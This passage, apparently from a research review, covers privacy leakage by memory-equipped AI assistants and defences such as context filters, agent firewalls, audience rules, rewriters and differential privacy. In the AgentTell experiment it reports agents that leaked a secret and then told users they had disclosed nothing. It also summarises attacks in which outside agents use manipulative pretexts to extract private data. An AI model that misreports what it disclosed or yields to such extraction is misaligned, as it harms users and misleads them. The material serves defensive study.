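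The guarantee weakens as the system releases more summaries. In the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up, so 40 summaries at 0.1 each give a total of 4. The upper limit on the colleagues' belief then rises from 5.5% to about 74%, though they might learn much less in practice.

Joint differential privacy works well for recommending popular restaurants but not for sharing rare discoveries. If only one user has found a way around a software fault, the lesson depends entirely on that user's data, so the system cannot reliably pass it on when ε is small. Such lessons are part of what makes a memory like MIXUA useful. The guarantee would also rule out telling a scheduler that a particular employee is free at 11, even when she wants her colleagues to know.

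The definition also does not protect an answer after the user passes it on. It restricts every answer except the woman's own reply, so if her assistant sends that reply to a colleague, he can infer as much from it as before.

### Software faults and incidents between accounts

Some exposures come from the software around a model, not from how the model uses personal information. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) describes a 2023 fault in the software connecting ChatGPT to Redis. If a request stopped partway through, some of its data could remain in a shared connection, and the next request could receive it. The exposed data included names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

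A missing permission check can have a similar result. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta fixes bug that leaked AI chats* describes how the security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia obtained other people's prompts and answers from Meta AI by changing the message identifier in his own requests. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found an incomplete check in a service that stores memories for groups of agents. The service had rules about which agents could read another group's entries, but when an agent requested an entry by its identifier, the software checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. After a fix on 31 May 2026, none of 36 repeated attempts succeeded.

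Meta's Muse agent exposed conversations through its sharing feature in October 2026. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that investigators at the security firm Claroc could open pages from more than 6,800 shared links, where they found loan applications, bank transactions and a workplace holiday calendar. Meta told *Ars Technica* that it had turned the feature off.

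The design of the links exposed the chats. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that each shared conversation had its own hostname, the part of a web address that identifies a site. The hostname contained a descriptive title and a random identifier. Computers look up hostnames in the domain name system, and some services keep searchable records of these lookups. Anyone who found a hostname in such a record could open the conversation. Users had chosen to share these chats, but not with everyone who could search the records.

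In all these cases, one person could read another's material because the software around the model failed to keep it separate. Telling the model to be more discreet would not have fixed the faulty connection, permission check or link. In PiSAs, by contrast, the memory software worked as designed, but the agents wrote facts into a store that the wrong people's agents could read. The cached dinner advice reveals one user's circumstances to another only if the cache ignores who is asking and the model's answer depends on the user.

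Personalisation can also make an ordinary fault more harmful. If a server sends a dinner menu to the wrong account, a generic menu reveals nothing about the intended user, but one based on their pregnancy, religion and finances may reveal a lot, especially if it includes their name.

An apparent leak may also be an invention. A language model can produce a convincing name, address and illness for someone who does not exist. Even if the details match a real person, the model may have learned them from a public web page or combined common details by chance. The user who sees the answer usually can't tell which of these happened, but the provider may be able to check its records for another customer's data in the model's context. Researchers can test for leaks by planting a random eight-digit number in one account and checking whether it appears in answers to another. A single random guess has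 a one in 100 million chance of matching the number, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

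## Limiting what the assistant knows before it answers

Keeping customers' accounts separate does not stop an assistant from using its own user's memories in a reply to someone else. One way to prevent this is to withhold a fact from the model unless the task needs it. Suppose software passes the user context through a filter f before the model reads it. In the notation that Fairoze's group uses, if f(c₁) = f(c₂), then for every prompt p

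M(p, f(c₁)) = M(p, f(c₂))

If context c₁ mentions a pregnancy and c₂ does not, but the filter turns both into the same text, even a trained observer cannot tell from the answer which context the user had. A privacy instruction does not guarantee this, because the model still receives the mention of pregnancy.

The guarantee holds only if the filter removes every clue to the pregnancy and leaves no sign of the removal. A note such as "health information removed" would break the guarantee if it appeared only in some users' contexts. A useful filter also has to let some facts through, or the assistant will not ask for the pasteurised cheese the woman needs.

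### Filtering facts by task

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, used a second model to choose which facts the assistant receives:

1. The user gives the assistant a task, such as booking a restaurant table.
2. Before the assistant contacts anyone, a separate model compares the task with each field in the user's data and selects the fields that are appropriate to share.
3. The assistant talks to the restaurant with only those fields in its context.
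4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the assistant can ask the user to approve it.

The filtering model never reads the restaurant's messages, so the restaurant cannot persuade it to release more.

The researchers tested the design on 20 invented users, each with 26 fields such as allergies, medications and religious beliefs. An outsider asked for one field at a time, either plainly or with a made-up reason for disclosing it, such as an alien invasion. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini Ultra. The harder cases involved fields and tasks where it was less obvious what the assistant should share.

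| Questions | Data the assistant received | Appropriate facts shared | Inappropriate facts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, clear cases | All | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| | Filtered | 88.7% | 97.2% |
| Plain, harder cases | All | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| | Filtered | 77.2% | 92.8% |
| Manipulative, clear cases | All | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| | Filtered | 87.3% | 96.7% |

The filter made a large difference against manipulation. When the outsider asked plainly about clear cases, which is closer to a colleague's email, the filter improved privacy by less than three percentage points and reduced usefulness by about ten. The tradeoff was better in the harder cases, where privacy improved by 14 points and usefulness fell by six.

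Gemini Ultra had also produced the labels for what was appropriate, which probably raised its scores, although the researchers checked them by hand. The test counted only answers to direct requests for a field, so it does not measure everything an outsider could infer from the fields the filter lets through. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that an email address made up of someone's full name can suggest their gender and ethnicity.

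The filter also depends on a precise description of the task. When the researchers gave it only the general area, such as recommendations, rather than the specific task, such as choosing a film, the average privacy score fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The score fell by only about three points for booking a table, but from 95.7% to 50.0% for film recommendations. Everyday requests to an assistant are often vague, and without a clear task the filter may have to let more information through.

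### Passing on less detail

A filter that passes or blocks whole facts cannot share just part of one. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, designed one that can also make a fact less precise. They combined it with a second barrier for messages from other companies' agents:

1. The assistant requests information from the user's data store.
2. A separate model receives the data and a set of rules for that type of task. It does not receive the assistant's request or any outside message.
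3. Following the rules, this model passes on each item, removes it or makes it vaguer. A home address might become "the Paris area", and an exact age might become "adult".
4. The second barrier turns each incoming message into fixed fields, such as a price or a date, and an ordinary program discards whatever does not fit.

Another model wrote the rules after comparing conversations where sharing was proper with others where an outside agent tried to extract private information.

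In a travel-planning test with GPT-5, outside agents obtained the private information they wanted in 88.5% of attempts without barriers, 29.3% with the data filter alone and 7.8% with both barriers. The assistant still covered 95.6% of what the trip required, down from 96.6% without them. Coverage rose by three points for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell by four for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An assistant therefore seems to need much less detail to plan a trip than it normally has.

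The researchers also built a version of AirGapAgent's filter, and outside agents succeeded in 67.3% of attempts against it, compared with 5.5% against the two barriers. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of making facts vaguer. The AirGapAgent version had no barrier for incoming messages, and in the main test that barrier alone reduced successful attempts to 20.7%. It also had to filter for relevance to a broad task covering restaurants, activities and insurance, and Bagdasarian's results suggest that a broad description weakens such a filter.

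Most of the remaining privacy failures came from giving too much detail. For example, an assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. The rules for travel also let dietary restrictions through, because restaurants need to know about them. Similar rules for the dinner invitation would hide the word "pregnant" but still let the assistant tell the colleague about the pasteurised cheese.

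### Checking who is in the conversation

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule based on the people present, not on the task:

1. When the assistant records a memory, the software stores a list of everyone who was in that conversation.
2. When a new message arrives, the software reads the list of current participants from the email or chat system.
3. It loads a memory only if every current participant is on that memory's list.
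4. If it cannot tell who is present, it loads only memories marked as public.

The condition for loading a memory m is

V ⊆ Aud(m)

where V is the set of people in the current conversation and Aud(m) is the set stored with the memory. Suppose the pregnant woman mentions her due date in a chat with her assistant and one colleague. The assistant can use the date when it next talks to that colleague, even in a different app, but not in the team's chat, where others would read it. When she is alone with the assistant, it can use everything.

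In 79 artificial scenarios, the software never loaded a forbidden fact. The fallback to public memories worked in all 16 scenarios that tested it. As Liu acknowledges, the first result follows from the rule itself, so the test mainly shows that the software applies the rule correctly. It does not measure how useful the assistant's replies remain.

The rule could exclude a lot of useful information, because people tell their assistants many things in private and the rule keeps those memories out of every conversation with anyone else. When the colleague asks what the woman can eat, her assistant would have to ask her first unless she had mentioned her diet in an earlier conversation that included him. The rule also blocks facts that everyone in a conversation already knows. If she tells five colleagues the same fact in five separate chats, the assistant cannot use it in a chat with all five.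 Liu accepts this because working out who knows what would require the software to interpret the memories, which could introduce new leaks.

Summaries need a further rule because one summary may combine memories with different audiences. *MAP-Graph* (2026) gives a combined memory only the permissions that all its sources share. If the woman and her manager may read one note, and the whole team may read another, only she and her manager may read a summary of both. If Liu's system cannot trace each fact in a summary about people to its source, only the owner may read that summary.

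Like joint differential privacy, these rules do not protect an answer that the user forwards to someone else.

### Private and shared stores

Software for groups of agents usually either shares all memories or keeps each agent's memories separate, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). Sharing all memories leaks private information, and keeping them separate prevents agents from learning from one another. A system with both private and shared memories has to sort each memory into one of the two groups.

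*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which a model extracts facts from a user's message and labels each one private or public. When another user's assistant later searches the memory, the search index leaves out the first user's private entries before ranking the rest, so keeping them secret does not depend on the answering model.

The researchers tested AIM on 672 invented interactions involving 93 users. The five models assigned the correct label 89.5% to 96.0% of the time, so even the best got about one label in 25 wrong. The index enforces a wrong label as strictly as a correct one. A private fact labelled public becomes available to every user, because AIM has no category for a team or a family. The labelling instructions treat health and personal preferences as private, and shared resources as public. The woman's note about the bistro with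 pasteurised cheese could reasonably count as a shared resource.

AIM was less successful at finding useful memories. A model rated the relevance of the memories AIM retrieved at 45.0% at best. The researchers think this may be because the system always fetches five candidates, even when few are relevant.

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with more precise permissions. It keeps a private and a shared store, and records access rights as a graph that links users, agents and resources. These rights can differ between users and change over time, so a colleague who leaves a project can lose access to its memories. The researchers say the system provably follows its access rules and that administrators can trace each memory operation. This guarantee doesn't protect against mistakes in the rules themselves, which someone still has to write and keep up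 to date.

An assistant with a shared memory also has to delete what users want removed. *GateMem* (2026) tested usefulness, access control and deletion together at 2,218 points in 91 long conversations among several people, and found a consistent tension among the three. Wang and colleagues, whose MIXUA system let very few planted facts reach other users, say that a real service should ask for users' consent before sharing what it learned from them, and should let them inspect and delete this material.

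### Judging which memories are relevant

A task filter needs a model that can identify which memories are relevant to the task. Several tests show that models often misjudge this when the memories are in their context.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, gave each of 18 models four to 16 memories about a user and a question from a different area of the user's life. They counted a failure if an irrelevant memory clearly affected any of three answers. The median failure rate was 53%, but GPT-5.2 failed on only 4.0% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 on 18.0% and Gemini 3 Pro on 59.5%. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause failures, so everyday rates are probably lower. When they randomly swapped the memories between questions, failures fell by a factor of two to 12.

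The study then tested two filters that choose memories before the model answers. One used embeddings to keep only the memories closest in meaning to the question, and the other used a separate model to choose which memories to keep. A second set of questions tested whether the assistant still used memories it needed.

| Filter | Irrelevant memory affected the answer | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
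|---|---|---|
| Similarity, no minimum | 50% | 20% |
| Similarity, strict minimum | 0% | 97% |
| No separate model | 50% | 19% |
| Separate model chooses | 31% | 27% |

The strict similarity filter prevented every failure of the first kind but made memory almost useless. The separate model was a better compromise, but what it let through still affected almost a third of the answers.

A memory can be close in meaning to a question and still be irrelevant, so similarity is a poor guide to what the assistant should retrieve. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) included questions that touched on a user's interests without being about the user. For these, one memory system retrieved entries with an average similarity of about 80% to the question. When nothing in memory was relevant, the systems usually retrieved entries anyway.

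Hu's group scored answers from 0 to 100 on how well they avoided unnecessary personal references. On unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory, 77.6 with a simple retrieval system and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate one. Across all the tests, which also covered flattery and repetition, adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Methods that filtered or condensed the retrieved memories recovered up to 20.0%, but the larger gains often came with worse recall of facts the user wanted the assistant to remember.

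Which preferences an assistant should apply also depends on who will receive the message. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write to recipients such as banks, lawyers and tax officials. The users had stored preferences for things like jokes, emojis or a nickname, and human annotators had marked which suited each message. One model explained a user's rental history to a tenant-screening company in the style of a comedian. GPT-5.2 applied 41.0% of the preferences marked unsuitable, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.5%.

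Some of these errors arose because nobody had told the models to be selective. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to use only suitable preferences, its rate of applying unsuitable ones fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its rate of applying suitable ones fell only from 88.7% to 84.9%. The same instruction only halved GPT-5.2's rate of applying unsuitable preferences, to 21.5%. A joke in a loan application is easier to recognise as inappropriate than a request for pasteurised cheese, so a filter may do worse with sensitive circumstances. Newer models may do better than those in the three tests.

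### Facts that reveal a secret only together

A filter that judges each memory separately could miss what several reveal in combination, even if every individual judgement is correct. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. None of the three records reveals much alone, but together they show where and when the user is going for counselling.

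The MemJoin benchmark contains 288 invented cases. In each case, several conversations together connected a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date, but no single conversation did. An assistant with access to memories of these conversations then received an ordinary task that did not require this information, such as writing to ask for a different payment date. Its instructions were not to volunteer private facts.

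The small model Qwen3.5-9B stated the complete secret in 22.9% of cases when it had the full conversations, in 5.9% to 13.9% when it had memories retrieved by one of six systems, and never when it had no history. A case counted only if at least two of three answers named the service, place and date and connected them to the right person. The test therefore leaves out partial disclosures and anything the recipient might infer.

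Yang and colleagues tried to prevent these disclosures in several ways before the model wrote its answer. The table shows the effect on two of the memory systems, A-Mem and MemGPT.

| Change | A-Mem: secret stated | A-Mem: task completed | MemGPT: secret stated | MemGPT: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
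| Hide or generalise personal details | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Replace names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Supply only the top memory | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

The assistant completed few tasks even without these changes, partly because many tasks also required it to leave out unrelated personal information. The completion rates are therefore only a rough guide to usefulness. In the table, replacing the names and codes that link records seems to reduce usefulness very little, but the assistant refused more often and became less helpful on tasks that needed facts from memory.

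Replacing the links reduced disclosure even when the model could still see the sensitive details. In 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A filter should therefore check which memories it supplies together, as well as what each one contains. For the pregnant woman, a note about avoiding alcohol, another about pasteurised cheese and a third about a long absence from March may each look harmless, but together they could reveal her pregnancy.

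### Settings and defaults

Many users never change a setting, so their privacy depends on what the assistant loads by default. Pulipaka's group reports that extracted system prompts suggest ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. According to OpenAI's more recent help page, ChatGPT searches stored material when doing so is likely to improve the response. This may load fewer memories, but those that help the user may not be suitable for everyone who reads the answer.

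Tools for building assistants, such as LangChain and Mem0, can separate memories by user, agent or session. As Liu notes, separating memories by user does not distinguish what someone said in private from what they said in a group. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which people run on their own computers, restrict who may talk to the agent but use one memory for all conversations. A colleague on the approved list could therefore receive an answer based on something the user told the agent in private.

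Users can limit the context themselves, but how much this helps depends on what each setting does. If the assistant has stored the fact that a user is pregnant, a temporary chat keeps this out of an answer only if the assistant ignores existing memories as well as saving no new ones. If each project has its own memory and the assistant uses no other, a pregnancy discussed in a health project cannot affect a work project, but that protection ends if the woman asks about maternity leave in the work project. Separate household profiles help only when the assistant recognises who is speaking, which the speech models in the VoxPrivacy tests often failed to do.

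A default that hides each user's memories from other users' assistants protects the woman without effort from her, but it does not limit what her own assistant tells her colleague. Leaving personal memory out of group chats would protect her there, although she would have to repeat anything she wanted the group to know. For messages to one person, Liu's rule is the safest of these defaults, although her assistant would often have to ask her what to say.

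## Changing how the answer is written

To arrange a safe meal, an assistant needs information about the pregnancy, or at least the diet that follows from it, so a filter cannot hide every sign of the pregnancy. The reply must instead be written to reveal less, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this, from careful phrasing to methods with mathematical guarantees.

### Asking for the need without the reason

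An assistant can often ask for something practical without saying why the user wants it. Huang and colleagues account for this when they measure how useful a reply is. If a user can't leave a hotel room by noon because of a meeting, a reply that asks for late checkout counts as complete even if it never mentions the meeting.

Leaving out the reason can hide a lot when the request is common, such as asking for a refrigerator in a hotel room. Suppose 1% of guests have type 1 diabetes, and 30% of them ask for a refrigerator, compared with 10% of other guests. The request then raises the probability of diabetes only from 1% to about 3%. But the dinner reply already leaves out the reason, so this change cannot improve it.

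### Removing cues before sending

A second model can check the draft for cues and edit them out. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, developed this method for people who post online:

1. One model reads the text and guesses private facts about the author, giving its evidence.
2. Another model deletes or generalises the passages behind those guesses.
3. The two models repeat these steps until the reader can no longer guess the facts, or until they reach a fixed number of rounds.

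The researchers tested the method on comments by 426 Reddit users, with GPT-4 as both reader and editor. A final GPT-4 reader correctly inferred 86.7% of the users' attributes, such as age and occupation, from the original comments. This fell to 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked names, places and similar details, and to 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. When GPT-4 edited without the reader's guesses, five rounds protected the users less than two rounds with them.

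Fifty people rated samples of the edited texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's versions scored 0.89 for readability, compared with 0.38 for the Microsoft tool's. But the score for preserving the original meaning fell from 0.79 after one round of editing to 0.67 after three.

Some cues are part of the subject itself. In one example the researchers describe, the editor removed every mention of the author's sex from a comment about shades of lipstick, but the reader still guessed correctly that she was a woman. Similarly, a message about food in pregnancy may remain recognisable until the editor removes the advice.

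Later work moved the editing onto the user's own device. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite comments by invented people and check its own results. Another model, GLM-5, then guessed eight attributes of these people and scored how much of the comments' meaning remained. The harder comments revealed facts mainly through context.

| Rewriter | Attributes guessed, main set | Meaning kept, main set | Attributes guessed, harder set | Meaning kept, harder set |
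|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft tool | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

GRASP hid more than Claude Haiku did but lost more of the meaning. Even with its most private version, a third of the attributes in the harder comments could still be guessed correctly.

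Anyone training such a rewriter risks teaching it to disguise cues instead of deleting them. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised only correct guesses by the reader used in training, the model learned to disguise cues just enough to mislead that reader, and a stronger reader recovered them. The researchers therefore penalised every confident guess, right or wrong, which pushed the model to delete the cues.

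Nobody has yet tested these rewriters on an assistant's replies. GRASP's eight attributes include income and marital status but not health, and the researchers say its performance on other attributes is unknown. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) reports that this kind of repeated editing can make a text useless when a small local model does it.

Losing meaning is also more serious in a reply than in an online comment. Huang and colleagues say that a rewriter for assistants must keep whatever the task requires, such as a scheduling constraint, and remove accommodations the task does not require. They count a restriction as required only if the assistant's memory states it, so such a rewriter could delete the request for pasteurised cheese if the memory mentioned only the woman's pregnancy.

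The information given to the rewriter also matters. If it gets only the draft, its output depends on the pregnancy only through the draft, so an ideal observer can learn no more about the pregnancy from the rewrite than from the draft. If the designer tells it to hide a pregnancy, it may give a new clue by avoiding the subject, as story-writing models did when told to hide a word. This is a deduction, since no study has compared the two kinds of rewriter.

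### Asking the user to approve the reply

When a useful reply is still revealing, Huang's group proposes that the assistant explain the risk and let the user decide. The reader in a rewriting system could supply the explanation, since people can understand its guesses, as Staab and colleagues point out. Before the dinner reply goes out, the assistant could tell the woman that her colleague may infer a pregnancy from the request for pasteurised cheese. She could then send the reply anyway, ask for the menu instead, or phone the restaurant herself.

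If she approves the message and sends it unchanged, her colleague can infer as much from it as they could without her approval, but she has chosen to take that risk. Under contextual integrity, this matters because the information then flows on terms she has accepted.

No study has tested how well such warnings work, but users who receive one with every message may stop reading them. The model that wrote the reply may also be a poor judge of what it reveals. In the AgentTell experiment, agents that had just leaked a secret often told the user that they had disclosed nothing personal, so a separate reader should write the warning.

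The timing of a reply can also reveal a user's circumstances. If the assistant answers most invitations within seconds but waits for the user's approval whenever a health condition affects the reply, a regular correspondent could learn to link delays to the user's health. The assistant could avoid this by asking for approval of every reply to a colleague, but the user would lose much of the convenience of having an assistant.

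### Fixed formats and decoys

Having the model answer by filling in a form gives it fewer ways to reveal something by accident. If every assistant answers a dinner invitation by choosing yes or no and one of three menus, no information can leak through the tone, length or subject of the message. Fairoze and colleagues recovered secret digits from such features, but they did not test whether making all answers the same length would stop their decoders.

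The choices on the form can still reveal the secret. Two options for attendance and three menus allow six replies, which can carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and a yes-or-no fact takes only one. For example, if only pregnant guests choose the third menu, that choice reveals the pregnancy. A fixed format works best when nearly everyone gives the same answer, as with the stock jokes that hid the secret words in Holtzman and West's experiment.

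A decoy points the reader towards a different explanation. The assistant might say that the woman is driving, which would explain why she is not drinking, but it would not explain the pasteurised cheese. It would also be a lie if she is not driving. If only pregnant users' assistants used this excuse, it would itself become a cue. In the story experiment, decoy words drew some of the leakage away from the real secret, but the effect varied greatly between models.

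### One answer for everyone

The strongest protection is an answer that does not depend on the user's circumstances. If the assistant gives each answer with the same probability to pregnant users as to other users, the total variation distance between the two groups' answers is zero. No observer can then have an advantage above zero, regardless of their training or how many such answers they have read.

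Such an answer can still give useful advice if it has conditional branches. Suppose the woman asks for a party menu to share with her colleagues. The assistant could write a general menu, then add that anyone who is pregnant should avoid unpasteurised soft cheese, that anyone with diabetes may want carbohydrate counts, and so on. Every user who asks for this would have to receive the same branches, in the same order and detail. If the pregnancy branch appeared only for pregnant users, it would disclose the pregnancy.

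The assistant can write the shared menu without any user context and then tell the woman, in a message that only she sees, which line applies to her. She still gets personal advice, but the menu her colleagues read contains no information about her.

One drawback of adding branches is that they make the answer longer. A 20-word branch for each of the ten attributes in InferPriv would add 200 words. Separate branches are also not enough if the advice for one condition changes when the user has another, because the answer must then cover combinations of conditions. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to write out.

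Conditional branches also fit people less well than personalised answers do. Users have to recognise which branches apply to them, and no answer will include a branch for every rare condition. *Safe for Whom?* found that general advice can be less safe for vulnerable people, and no study has measured how much safer conditional branches would make it.

A branched answer also doesn't help when the colleague asks directly what the woman can eat. A shared answer might instead be a request to see the menu, which every assistant would send whether or not its user has a special diet.

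### Text generation with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy offers a compromise, because it lets a private fact influence the answer by a limited amount. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, applied it to the generation of each token:

1. Software marks the private words in the context.
2. The model computes the probabilities for the next token twice, once with the private words and once without them.
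3. The software mixes the results, using p = λ × p_with + (1 − λ) × p_without.
4. It chooses the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture within a set distance of p_without, then draws the next token from the mixture.

The researchers used DP-Fusion to paraphrase human rights judgments, with an ε between 16 and 66. They measured quality by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the original document, where 1 is the best possible score. The unprotected model scored 1.03 and DP-Fusion scored 1.42 to 1.46. Deleting the private words before paraphrasing scored 1.46, so DP-Fusion preserved little extra quality despite being more complicated.

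An attacker then tried to pick the deleted words from five candidates, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. One of the strongest attacks was right 63% of the time without protection, 28% after simple deletion and 26% to 29% with DP-Fusion. These results are much more reassuring than the formal guarantee. Even without the small allowance δ, an ε of 16 would allow an observer's estimate of the chance that someone is pregnant to rise from 5% to 99.9998%.

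The guarantee also covers only the marked words. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) warns that one personal fact can affect many tokens, so a limit on individual tokens does not automatically limit what the text reveals about that fact. To keep the pregnancy private, the software would also have to mark the diet, the appointments and the dates of leave.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-DP*, protect whole facts instead. Users choose which facts in their profile to share and which to withhold. For each withheld fact, software on the user's side sends the model a broad category drawn at random from a public list, with categories closer to the truth more likely. A category y with a similarity score s between 0 and 1 has a probability proportional to

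exp(ε × s / 2)

When several facts are withheld, ε is split between them. The guarantee holds for any answer the model writes, because the model never receives the original values.

In one example with a total ε of 64, a profile listed a job as a cultural project manager, internships in European cultural projects and a master's degree. The software instead sent the categories "managers", "clerical support workers" and a bachelor's degree. A wrong category may do little harm in a request to edit a CV, but a randomly chosen diet could be dangerous for a pregnant woman.

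The better-protected version of the method kept 89% of the facts that users wanted to share, while methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% at a similar level of protection. Measured disclosure of withheld facts never exceeded 35%, even with ε as high as 8,192. An ε that high guarantees almost no privacy, so the protection at that level must come mainly from using broad categories rather than from randomness.

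The formal guarantee treats shared facts as public. If the woman withholds her pregnancy but shares her diet, the guarantee does not cover what her diet reveals about the pregnancy. Li and colleagues therefore have the software blur related facts too, such as an occupation that reveals a withheld work history. This reduced disclosure in their tests, but blurring the woman's diet could also cause the answer to leave out the pasteurised cheese.

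Stronger privacy guarantees have often reduced quality sharply in systems that search a collection of private documents. *ScoreShield* (2026) reports that adding noise to the search with an ε of 1 or 10 cut one model's accuracy to between 4.6 and 6.1, compared with a baseline of 26.1. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) tested two private methods on court cases, with ε between 1 and 20. Perplexity rose from 1.55 without protection to about 2.3 with one method and to at least 278 with the other.

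Generating private text can also require a lot of computation. *InvisibleInk* (2025) states that the best earlier method needed at least 100 times as much as ordinary generation. None of these experiments used an assistant's replies to another person, so the loss of quality in such replies is unknown.

### The dinner reply under three designs

The table applies three of these designs to the invented figures for the dinner reply. The calculations follow from the definitions, but no study has tested them on real replies.

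| Design | Pregnant users who ask for pasteurised cheese | Other users who ask | Advantage | Probability of pregnancy after reading the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 40% | 2% | 0.38 | 51% if it has the request |
| Cue removed | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| Same branched request from everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| Added randomness | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 9.5% if it has the request |

With the cue removed, the assistant accepts the invitation without mentioning the cheese. The colleague learns nothing from that detail, but the woman has to arrange a safe meal herself. The zero in the table also depends on the rewriter leaving no other trace of the pregnancy, and the tests on Reddit comments give little reason to expect that.

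In the branched design, every assistant asks the restaurant to mark dishes that contain unpasteurised cheese, alcohol, pork, nuts or gluten. The woman can then choose safely from the menu, and her colleague cannot tell which item matters to her. The message is longer, the restaurant has to do more work, and most guests do not need the information. The design protects her only if other people's assistants send the same request.

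In the random design, the software adds the request to some replies from users who are not pregnant. Pregnant users ask as often as before, so they lose nothing. However, in every 1,000 users, another 171 ask for cheese they do not need. Raising the other users' rate to 40% would eliminate the advantage, but it would take 361 unnecessary requests.

Randomness protects a user less well over several dinners. If the software makes a new random choice each time, and all five of five replies ask for pasteurised cheese, the probability that she is pregnant rises from 5% to about 63%. The software could instead choose once for each user and repeat the choice, so that later replies add no new evidence. But a user who isn't pregnant might then wonder why her assistant always asks for pasteurised cheese, and her colleagues might wrongly conclude that she is pregnant.

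### Training models to respect privacy

Developers can also train a model to write discreetly in the first place. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method based on contextual integrity, in which a structured prompt makes the model reason, before it answers, about which information is appropriate to share. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this reasoning by rewarding better outputs on artificial examples.

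Reasoning about what to share does not necessarily stop a model from including cues that let a reader infer a sensitive attribute. In InferPriv, more reasoning made GPT-6.1-Sol much less likely to name the attribute but hardly reduced the cues. A reward that only penalised stated facts might have the same effect. GRASP's penalty for confident guesses looks more suitable, although nobody has used it to train an assistant that writes to other people.

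Fairoze and colleagues argue that a successful defence would have to make the model's answers almost independent of the protected value. If the secret comes from a short list, such as the two-digit numbers, developers could train the model to produce each possibility equally often. Facts expressed in ordinary language are harder to protect this way, because nobody knows every phrase whose probability would have to stay the same, and it is unclear whether training on many examples would generalise.

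Later training can also undo what a model has learned about privacy. Goel and colleagues first found this with examples of proactive office assistants, then repeated the test with ordinary public datasets. From each dataset they took 3,000 examples, which they used to train two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. After training on conversations about emotional experiences, the models' accuracy on a test of privacy norms fell by 24.3% and 20.4% respectively. Customer support conversations reduced it by 17.1% and 18.9%, but school mathematics problems had almost no effect.

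The training data contained nothing malicious, and the usual tests did not reveal the loss of privacy. Scores on a test of harmful agent behaviour changed by at most 2%, and scores on common-sense questions stayed the same or improved. Adding irrelevant personal details to the emotional conversations made the loss of privacy worse. These were older models, and the privacy test did not measure inference from cues. Still, a developer who adapts a discreet model to sound warmer could make it less discreet without noticing.

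### Testing a defence

A check for stated facts cannot show that any of these designs prevents leakage, because it examines one answer at a time and leakage depends on how answers differ between users. The branched menu would fail the check because it contains the word "pregnant", although it reveals nothing about who asked for it, while the original dinner reply would pass despite leaking.

A better test would compare answers written with and without the fact, and give them to an observer who has studied the system:

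1. Researchers write contexts for many different users and make two versions of each, one with the pregnancy and one with unrelated material of similar length.
2. They run the complete system on ordinary requests and collect the same number of replies from each version. The system includes any filter, rewriter or delay for approval.
3. They train a classifier on the replies for some users, then test it on users and requests it has not seen.
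4. They report its advantage and how many pregnant users it identifies at a very low false positive rate.
5. They check separately whether the user got what she needed, including the safe meal.

Each defence needs its own classifier, because one trained on unprotected replies may rely on cues the defence has removed and miss ones it has added. The researchers should also include users with similar dietary needs for other reasons, such as transplant patients, to learn whether the observer detects pregnancy or just a careful diet. Testing ordinary readers, both people and models, would show how much of the leakage they can notice without training.

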